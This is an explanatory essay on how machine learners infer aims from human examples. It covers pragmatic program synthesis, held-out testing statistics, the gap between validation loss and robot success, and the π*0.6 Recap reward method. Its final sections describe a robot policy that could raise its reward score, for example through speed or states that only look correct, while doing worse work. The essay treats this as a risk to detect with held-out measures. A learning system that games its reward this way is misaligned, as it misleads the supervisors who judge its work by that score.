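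A learner that assumes a teacher chose its examples can draw conclusions from that choice. *Program Synthesis with Pragmatic Communication* (Pu, Ellis and colleagues, 2020) applies this idea, which linguists call pragmatics, to programming by example. The paper starts with a user who types "Mr Feynman" beside "Richard Feynman". One earlier system had a prior against fixed text, so it took the "r" in "Mr" from "Richard" and turned "Stephen Wolfram" into "Ms Wolfram". Designers can patch such failures one by one, but Pu and colleagues instead ask why an informative user would have picked this example to convey that program.

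The calculation has three stages. A literal listener $L_0$ treats all programs that fit the examples $D$ as equally likely. A speaker $S_1$ who has program $g$ in mind tends to pick examples from which the literal listener would guess $g$. A pragmatic listener $L_1$ then works backwards from the speaker's choice:

$$L_0(g \mid D) \propto \mathbf{1}[g \text{ fits } D], \qquad S_1(D \mid g) \propto L_0(g \mid D), \qquad L_1(g \mid D) \propto S_1(D \mid g).$$

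Suppose the spreadsheet has two rows, "Ada Lovelace" and "Grace Hopper", and the user fills in Ada's. The four name programs then produce these outputs.

| Program | Literal listener's probability for it, given Ada's row | The same, given Grace's row | Chance that the speaker picks Ada's row | Pragmatic listener's probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First initial, then the last word | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31% |
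| First initial, then the second word | 1/4 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 31% |
| The fixed text "A. ", then the last word | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 | 19% |
| The fixed text "A. Lovelace" | 1/4 | 1 | 1/5 | 19% |

A user who wanted a fixed "A" would have had a strong reason to fill in Grace's row, where that aim would be obvious. Choosing Ada's row is therefore evidence against both fixed-text programs, even though no designer has ranked them lower. The last-word and second-word programs remain tied, because users with either aim have the same reasons to choose one row over the other.

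Pu and colleagues tested the idea with 48 people, who placed symbols on a seven-by-seven grid to get a computer to reproduce a pattern. The computer showed its best guess after every symbol. People communicated more efficiently with the pragmatic version than with the literal one. The system chose among 17,976 programs, few enough to compute every probability exactly. The calculation has to cover all the other examples the user might have given, which becomes impractical for a language like Python. *Efficient Pragmatic Program Synthesis with Informative Specifications* (2022) keeps the same model of speaker and listener and looks for ways to use it with less computation.

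The participants knew they were communicating with a machine and had been told to place symbols strategically. An office worker, by contrast, may fill in Ada's row because it is at the top. Her choice is then no evidence about the program, and the shift from 25% to 31% in the table is unjustified.

### When the learner expects a teacher and doesn't have one

Milli and Dragan investigated whether it is worse to mistake someone who is just doing the task for a teacher, or the reverse. In their example, a robot watches a person to find out whether walking on the grass is allowed. Pavement is always allowed. If grass is allowed too, a person who is just walking somewhere takes either route with equal probability, but a teacher always crosses the grass to show that it is allowed. If grass is forbidden, both keep to the pavement.

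Suppose the robot starts with even odds and sees the person take the pavement. If it assumes an ordinary walker, the probability that grass is allowed is

$$\frac{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12}{\tfrac12 \times \tfrac12 + \tfrac12 \times 1} = \frac13.$$

A robot that assumes the person is a teacher, and sees them avoid the grass, assigns zero probability to grass being allowed. If the person is actually an ordinary walker and grass is allowed, this robot will be certain of the wrong answer half the time. The opposite mistake does less harm. A robot that assumes an ordinary walker, and sees a teacher avoid the grass, will correctly conclude that grass is probably forbidden, but with less confidence than it could have.

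This asymmetry holds in any task where the person and the robot share the same payoff. Let $H_D$ be a person doing the task and $H_T$ a teacher, and let $R_D$ and $R_T$ be robots that respond in the best way to each. The payoffs $U$ satisfy

$$U(H_T, R_T) \ge U(H_T, R_D) \ge U(H_D, R_D) \ge U(H_D, R_T).$$

The first inequality holds because $R_T$ is the best response to a teacher. The second holds because the teacher chooses demonstrations to help $R_D$, and so does at least as well with it as someone who isn't trying to teach. The third holds because $R_D$ is the best response to a person doing the task. A robot that expects a teacher therefore gets the best result if the person is teaching and the worst if the person is only doing the task.

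On the data from Ho's experiment, the literal robot inferred the reward slightly more accurately than the robot that expected a teacher, even when people were trying to teach, though the difference was not statistically significant. This was surprising because the model of teaching came from cognitive science and its settings had been chosen to match these same demonstrations.

One reason is that not everyone told to teach does so. The teaching model described only 70% of people better than the literal model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated a population with that mixture, the accuracy of the robot that used the teaching model fell to 90%, while the accuracy of the one that used the literal model hardly changed. The fall was too small to explain the result with real people, who must also have departed from the teaching model in ways nobody has identified.

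A model that predicts people better does not necessarily solve this. Milli and Dragan construct a small dataset on which one model makes the observed demonstrations four times as likely as another does, yet is worse at inferring the aims behind them. It predicts better only on demonstrations that reveal the aim anyway, and does worse on the ambiguous ones, where the robot needs help. A designer who compares models of operators by how well they predict joystick movements could therefore choose the wrong one for inverse reinforcement learning.

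A literal reading is the safer default when nobody knows how the supervisor chose the examples. Milli and Dragan suggest putting the effort into making robots easier to teach. In *Nonverbal Robot Feedback for Human Teachers*, Huang, Huang and colleagues (2019) tested one way to do this by having the learner show what it expects the teacher to do next. In an online study, 87 people taught a simulated character to sort objects into three bins. Some objects belonged in the nearest bin and others in the bin of the same shape. Before the teacher placed each object, the character moved towards the bin it expected the teacher to choose.

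When the character started with a strong preference for the nearest bin, people gave more examples of the shape rule when they could see its guesses, and it ended up sorting more accurately. In another version, the character could not represent shape, so it could not learn that rule. Seeing the guesses did not lead to better sorting in that version, but people were less likely to overestimate what the character had learned. Everyone taught without the guesses first, so practice may explain part of the difference.

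Huang and colleagues then repeated the biased version with 17 students and a real robot that turned its head towards the bin it predicted. They didn't tell the students what the movement meant. Nine students understood it, and the robot learned better only with them. Some of the others thought the robot was nodding.

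## Checking the result when there is no reward to measure

Corrections and well-chosen questions improve what a learner knows, but someone still has to decide whether the finished program or policy is good enough to use. Without a reward function, they can't run it and add up the reward, so they have to choose a test, and that choice determines part of the objective that nobody wrote down. For example, a factory that accepts any housing seated in its fixture has decided, perhaps without noticing, that scratches don't matter. Adding a surface inspection would make scratches part of the objective.

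### Testing a program on other rows

Suppose a program has learned from two examples to shorten names and has filled in a column of 10,000 rows. To test it, the user picks $m$ other rows at random as held-out examples, works out the right answer for each, and compares it with the program's. If the program is wrong on a fraction $e$ of the column, the chance that it gets all $m$ right is $(1-e)^m$.

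To rule out an error rate above 5% with 95% confidence, the user needs enough rows that a program this bad would pass at most 5% of the time:

$$0.95^m \le 0.05, \qquad m \ge \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.95} = 58.4.$$

So the program has to get 59 rows right in a row. Lower error rates take many more.

| Error rate to rule out, with 95% confidence | Correct answers needed, with no mistakes |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
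| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the program makes one mistake, the user needs 93 rows in total to draw the same conclusion about a 5% error rate.

The test result holds only for the population of rows the user sampled from. *Interactive Program Induction with Language Model Priors* treats the choice of this population, which determines where the program has to be right, as separate from the choice of prior over programs. Suppose the program extracts the second word as the surname, and 2% of the people in the column have a middle name. The program will pass a test of 59 random rows 30% of the time, and the user may reasonably accept a 2% error rate. In another office's list, where 40% of people have a middle name, the same program is wrong on 40% of rows. Testing the first 59 rows of a sorted column can also mislead, because those rows may not represent the rest of the column.

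The test rows also have to stay out of the learning process. If the program fails on one of them and the user adds that row to the examples, a second test on the same rows is much weaker evidence that the program works. Testing many programs on the same rows also weakens the evidence. If 20 programs each get 5% of rows wrong, independently of one another, there is a 63% chance that at least one will pass all 59 test rows.

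Chan and Cotterell give a bound that allows for this. If a program had prior probability $p$ and gets all $N$ test rows right, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ its error rate is at most

$$\frac{\ln(1/p) + \ln(1/\delta)}{N}.$$

The bound covers every candidate at once, so the computer can choose among them after seeing the results. With $\delta = 0.05$, a program that started with a probability of 1% needs 153 correct rows to bring the bound below 5%, and one that started at 50% needs 74.

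### Why predicting the operator is not enough

The equivalent test for a robot is to hold back some recordings and measure how far the policy's predicted actions are from the operator's. This takes little effort, and behaviour cloning tries to reduce the same error. But in 2021, Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues showed in *What Matters in Learning from Offline Human Demonstrations for Robot Manipulation* that this error can be a poor guide to which policy is best. They saved many versions of each policy during training and ran them in simulation. The version with the lowest error on held-out recordings had a success rate between 10% and 100% lower, in relative terms, than the best version. Choosing the last version was just as unreliable.

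Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, made a similar comparison on a real arm, which had to pick up a green ball between two red ones and drop it in a basket. Cowling trained four types of policy on between 12 and 200 demonstrations, then compared their errors on 25 other demonstrations with their success rates over 930 attempts in total. More demonstrations lowered the error and raised the success rate for every type. But ranking the types by error almost reversed their ranking by success rate. The policy with the lowest error, a diffusion policy, succeeded in 3 of 110 attempts.

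That policy never moved the arm in 96% of its attempts. Operators had often paused before starting, so holding still was the right prediction for the first images of a recording. Testing on held-out recordings can't reveal this failure, because the operator eventually moved in every recording. When Cowling cut the pauses from the training data, success rose from 2 in 40 attempts to 34 in 70, an improvement that nothing in the prediction errors had suggested.

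The clearest comparison is between two policies whose errors Cowling measured over the same number of future steps, after training on 200 demonstrations.

| | SmolVLA | π0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Error on held-out recordings | 4.98 | 5.11 |
| Attempts in which the arm moved | 53% | 100% |
| Success when it moved | 71% | 73% |
| Success overall | 38% | 73% |

Prediction error was a fair guide to what happened once the arm was moving, but it was almost useless for predicting whether the arm would move at all. This result comes from one task on one arm, tested in dimmer light than in the recordings, so other robots may fail in other ways.

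For diffusion and flow-matching policies, the training loss is an even worse guide than the error in the final action. In Cowling's tests, this loss, measured on held-out recordings, rose two- to fivefold during training, while the error in the final actions stayed level or fell by up to 29%. Stopping at the lowest loss would have ended training a tenth of the way through. The loss averages the network's predictions over every level of noise, but the robot carries out only the final action.

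Averaging the error over a whole recording also gives a lot of weight to movements that hardly matter. A gripper carrying a bottle can pass high or low over the table, but it has to line up with the bottle before it closes. In *Critical Interval MSE*, Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026) used an AI model to mark the critical stretches of each held-out recording, such as grasping and inserting, and measured the error only there, allowing for small differences in timing. Across 27 simulated policies, the rank correlation between error and success improved from −0.61 to −0.87, where −1 would be a perfect ranking. The correlation was weaker, at −0.69, on skills missing from the training data. The method helps choose which policies to try first, but it would probably not have detected Cowling's motionless arm, because the start of a recording is not usually a critical stretch.

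### What thirty trials can show

The robot therefore has to attempt the task. If the trials are independent and the conditions stay the same, the calculation from the spreadsheet applies. After 30 successes in 30 attempts, the highest failure rate still compatible with the result at 95% confidence is

$$e = 1 - 0.05^{1/30} = 9.5\%.$$

The robot could still be dropping almost one housing in ten. Ruling out a failure rate above 1% takes 299 successes in a row, or about 50 hours if each attempt lasts ten minutes. With so few trials, it is also hard to tell which of two policies is better. If one succeeds in 30 of 30 trials and the other in 27, two equally good policies would show a gap at least that large 24% of the time by chance.

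The conditions of the trials matter as much as their number. Cowling's diffusion policies started moving in 2 of 50 attempts in ordinary room light and in 16 of 50 in brighter light. *Learning from Fleet Experience* (2026) reports a more careful test, with 120 trials of each policy on two robots that had supplied none of the training data. One policy folded a T-shirt correctly in 118 of its 120 trials, which puts its failure rate between about 0.5% and 6%. That range applies to the same model of robot and a shirt already laid flat on the table.

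### What a success rate hides

Every trial also needs a definition of success. *π\*0.6* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) counts a T-shirt as folded if the robot takes it from a basket, folds it and stacks it in the top right corner of the table within 200 seconds. A shirt that takes 199 seconds counts the same as one that takes 60, so a policy that copies its operators' detours can have a perfect success rate and still be too slow to be worth using.

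Success rates also don't measure force. A door counts as open however hard the robot pushes it, so a success rate can miss improvements like the one in *Hidden Variables Behind Real-Robot Data Quality*, where compliant control cut peak contact forces by 55–71%. If each opening wears the hinge slightly, the damage may not be visible after 30 trials.

Side effects are harder still to check, because the person writing the test has to think of them in advance. A checklist about housings has no place to record a cable that works loose. An observer watching the trials might notice it, so it can help to have one and ask for comments as well as a yes or no.

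Companies that use robots every day measure performance in other ways. Physical Intelligence, for example, measured how often people had to step in during a full load of laundry and how often the robot missed a grasp at least twice in a row. Adding recordings from Weave, the company using the robots, to the training data halved the interventions and cut the repeated misses by 42%. However, the intervention rate also depends on how long the people watching wait before stepping in.

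### Turning outcomes into a reward: π\*0.6

Once people have judged a robot's attempts, their judgments can also become training data. Physical Intelligence did this with π\*0.6, a general-purpose robot policy that it announced in November 2025. The method, called Recap, works as follows:

1. The policy learns from tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations on many tasks and robots, and then from demonstrations of the task in question.
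2. The robot attempts the task. People label each attempt as a success or a failure, and in some attempts an expert takes over to correct mistakes.
3. A second network, the value function, learns to predict from the camera images how many steps remain until success.
4. The system uses these predictions to label each recorded action "positive" or "negative".
5. The policy trains again on all the data, good and bad, with the label as part of its input. When the robot is working, the system always supplies the label "positive".

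The engineers can then repeat steps 2 to 5. The reward behind the value function is

$$r_t = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{at the end of a successful attempt} \\ -C_{\text{fail}} & \text{at the end of a failed attempt} \\ -1 & \text{at every other step,} \end{cases}$$

where $C_{\text{fail}}$ is a large number. The label for an action depends on its advantage, which is the reward over the next few steps plus the change in predicted value. Suppose the value function predicts that 300 steps remain, and 50 steps later it predicts 230. The advantage is $-50 - 230 + 300 = 20$, so the robot has saved 20 steps. If the second prediction were 280, it would have lost 30. The action gets a positive label if its advantage is above a threshold set for the task.

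A value function lets the system trace a late failure to an early mistake. Physical Intelligence's 2025 announcement, *π\*0.6*, gives the example of a robot that picks up an espresso machine's filter holder at the wrong angle and later struggles to insert it. The value function's estimate should fall at the bad grasp, well before the failed insertion.

Experts' corrections always get a positive label, whatever the value function predicts. Amin and colleagues call this reasonable if experts always correct well, but note that even experts can't guarantee consistent corrections or improve subtle qualities such as overall speed.

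Practice on the robot more than doubled successes per hour and roughly halved the failure rate on espresso making and folding varied laundry, compared with the version that had only demonstrations of the task. Success rates exceeded 90% on every task except varied laundry, which the team measured on button-up shirts, one of the hardest items.

Those tests don't separate the effect of the labels from that of the corrections, but two others do, because the robots practised without corrections. In the first, they folded T-shirts and shorts, making 300 attempts in each of two rounds, and successes per hour rose by 50%. In the second, a shirt counted only if its collar was centred and facing up, and the team laid it out in a way that often led the earlier policy to fold it wrongly. After two rounds of 600 attempts, without new demonstrations, the robot succeeded 97% of the time. When the robots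 assembled boxes, successes per hour fell after the first round, even with corrections, then doubled after the second.

### What came after it

Several teams built on this idea in 2026. *RL Token* (Xu, Springenberg and colleagues, 2026) leaves the large policy unchanged and trains two small networks to adjust its actions, using a reward of 1 for success and 0 otherwise. A few hours of practice raised the success rate for inserting a screw from 20% to 65%. The robot became faster than expert operators on the hardest part of some tasks. According to Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026), the company then trained a single general policy on data from Recap's practice runs, labelled for speed and quality. This policy matched the success rates of the specialised π\*0.6 policies and was sometimes faster.

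Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) found in *SimPT* that when data are scarce, the value function can overfit the few attempts it learns from and its predictions can fluctuate from moment to moment, which leads to wrong labels. They used cross-fitting, in which a value function scores only attempts it did not learn from, and smoothed the predictions. Success at plugging in a network cable rose from 18 to 24 out of 25 trials.

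*Learning from Fleet Experience* describes a method that uses no value function and ran on up to 96 robots at once. People only labelled outcomes and reset the scene. When a robot failed, software took up to three seconds of the recording from just before the end and searched all the robots' successful attempts for similar moments. The policy then trained more often on what the robots had done in those moments. Success at packing a phone and its accessories into a box rose from 79.2% to 98.3%. The average over five tasks rose from 81.0% to 97.3%, while people steering the same kind of robot averaged about 81%.

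Simply copying successful attempts worked much less well. In a test with 16 robots, the full method packed the phone correctly 86.7% of the time. Without the search for relevant moments, the success rate was 64.2%, lower than before the practice began. The paper also reports that its method beat Recap, but the comparison used only one round of Recap, and the results with the boxes had shown that one round may not be enough.

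### Scores that estimate progress

A label at the end of a ten-minute attempt gives no feedback along the way, so some researchers train a model to estimate from images how much of the task is complete. Many of these models learn from successful demonstrations by assuming that later images show more progress, as Zhang, Wu and colleagues explain in *Progress Reward Modeling for Robotic Learning* (2026). The assumption fails when an operator pauses or puts a housing down to get a better grip. Zhang, Wu and colleagues also point out that a score can improve a policy without measuring progress accurately, and that an accurate score may be unsuitable for controlling a robot.

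*RARM* (2026) warns that progress models can give high scores to states that look right but are physically wrong. For example, a housing resting on the rim of its fixture might look seated from above. *Large Reward Models* (2026) scored 60 real attempts per task, then copied the high-scoring ones more often and discarded the low-scoring ones. Scoring with a general-purpose AI model gave the best result on one task but had mixed effects overall, while a model trained specifically to score robots gave more consistent improvements.

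### Whether the score captures the supervisor's aim

Outcome labels probably bring a robot closer to what the supervisor wants. People can often recognise a well-folded shirt even when they can't describe one in numbers, and the success labels for π\*0.6 combined several human judgments of quality. The labels also cover the robot's own mistakes, which demonstrations rarely show. In the collar test, the robot used them to learn a requirement that it had not learned reliably from demonstrations. These methods also keep the policy close to behaviour that was already recorded or learned, which limits its room to find a strange way of scoring well.

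The case that the score replaces the aim starts with the penalty of 1 per step. No operator asked for it. It came from the designers, who wanted a rule that would suit almost any task, and together with $C_{\text{fail}}$ it sets a price on failure. Suppose a fast route takes 40 seconds and fails 6% of the time, while a careful one takes 60 seconds and fails 2% of the time. If failed attempts last as long as successful ones, the careful route scores better only when

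$$60 + 0.02\,C_{\text{fail}} < 40 + 0.06\,C_{\text{fail}},$$

which means that a failure must cost more than 500 seconds. An engineer has therefore settled a tradeoff that used to be the worker's. Scratches and strained hinges cost nothing unless the people labelling the attempts look for them. The published gains don't settle the matter either, because success and speed are exactly what the reward measures.

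The success labels seem to capture whatever part of the aim a rater can see and has been asked to judge. The time penalty is a substitute for the aim, and it is harmless when the supervisor also wants speed and the robot can't save time by being rough, but nobody can check that from the training score. A factory could check it by keeping one measure out of training, such as peak force or an inspector's ratings of housings from the old and new policies, mixed together without labels. If successes per hour rise while the inspector's ratings fall, the robot has learned to raise its score by doing worse work.
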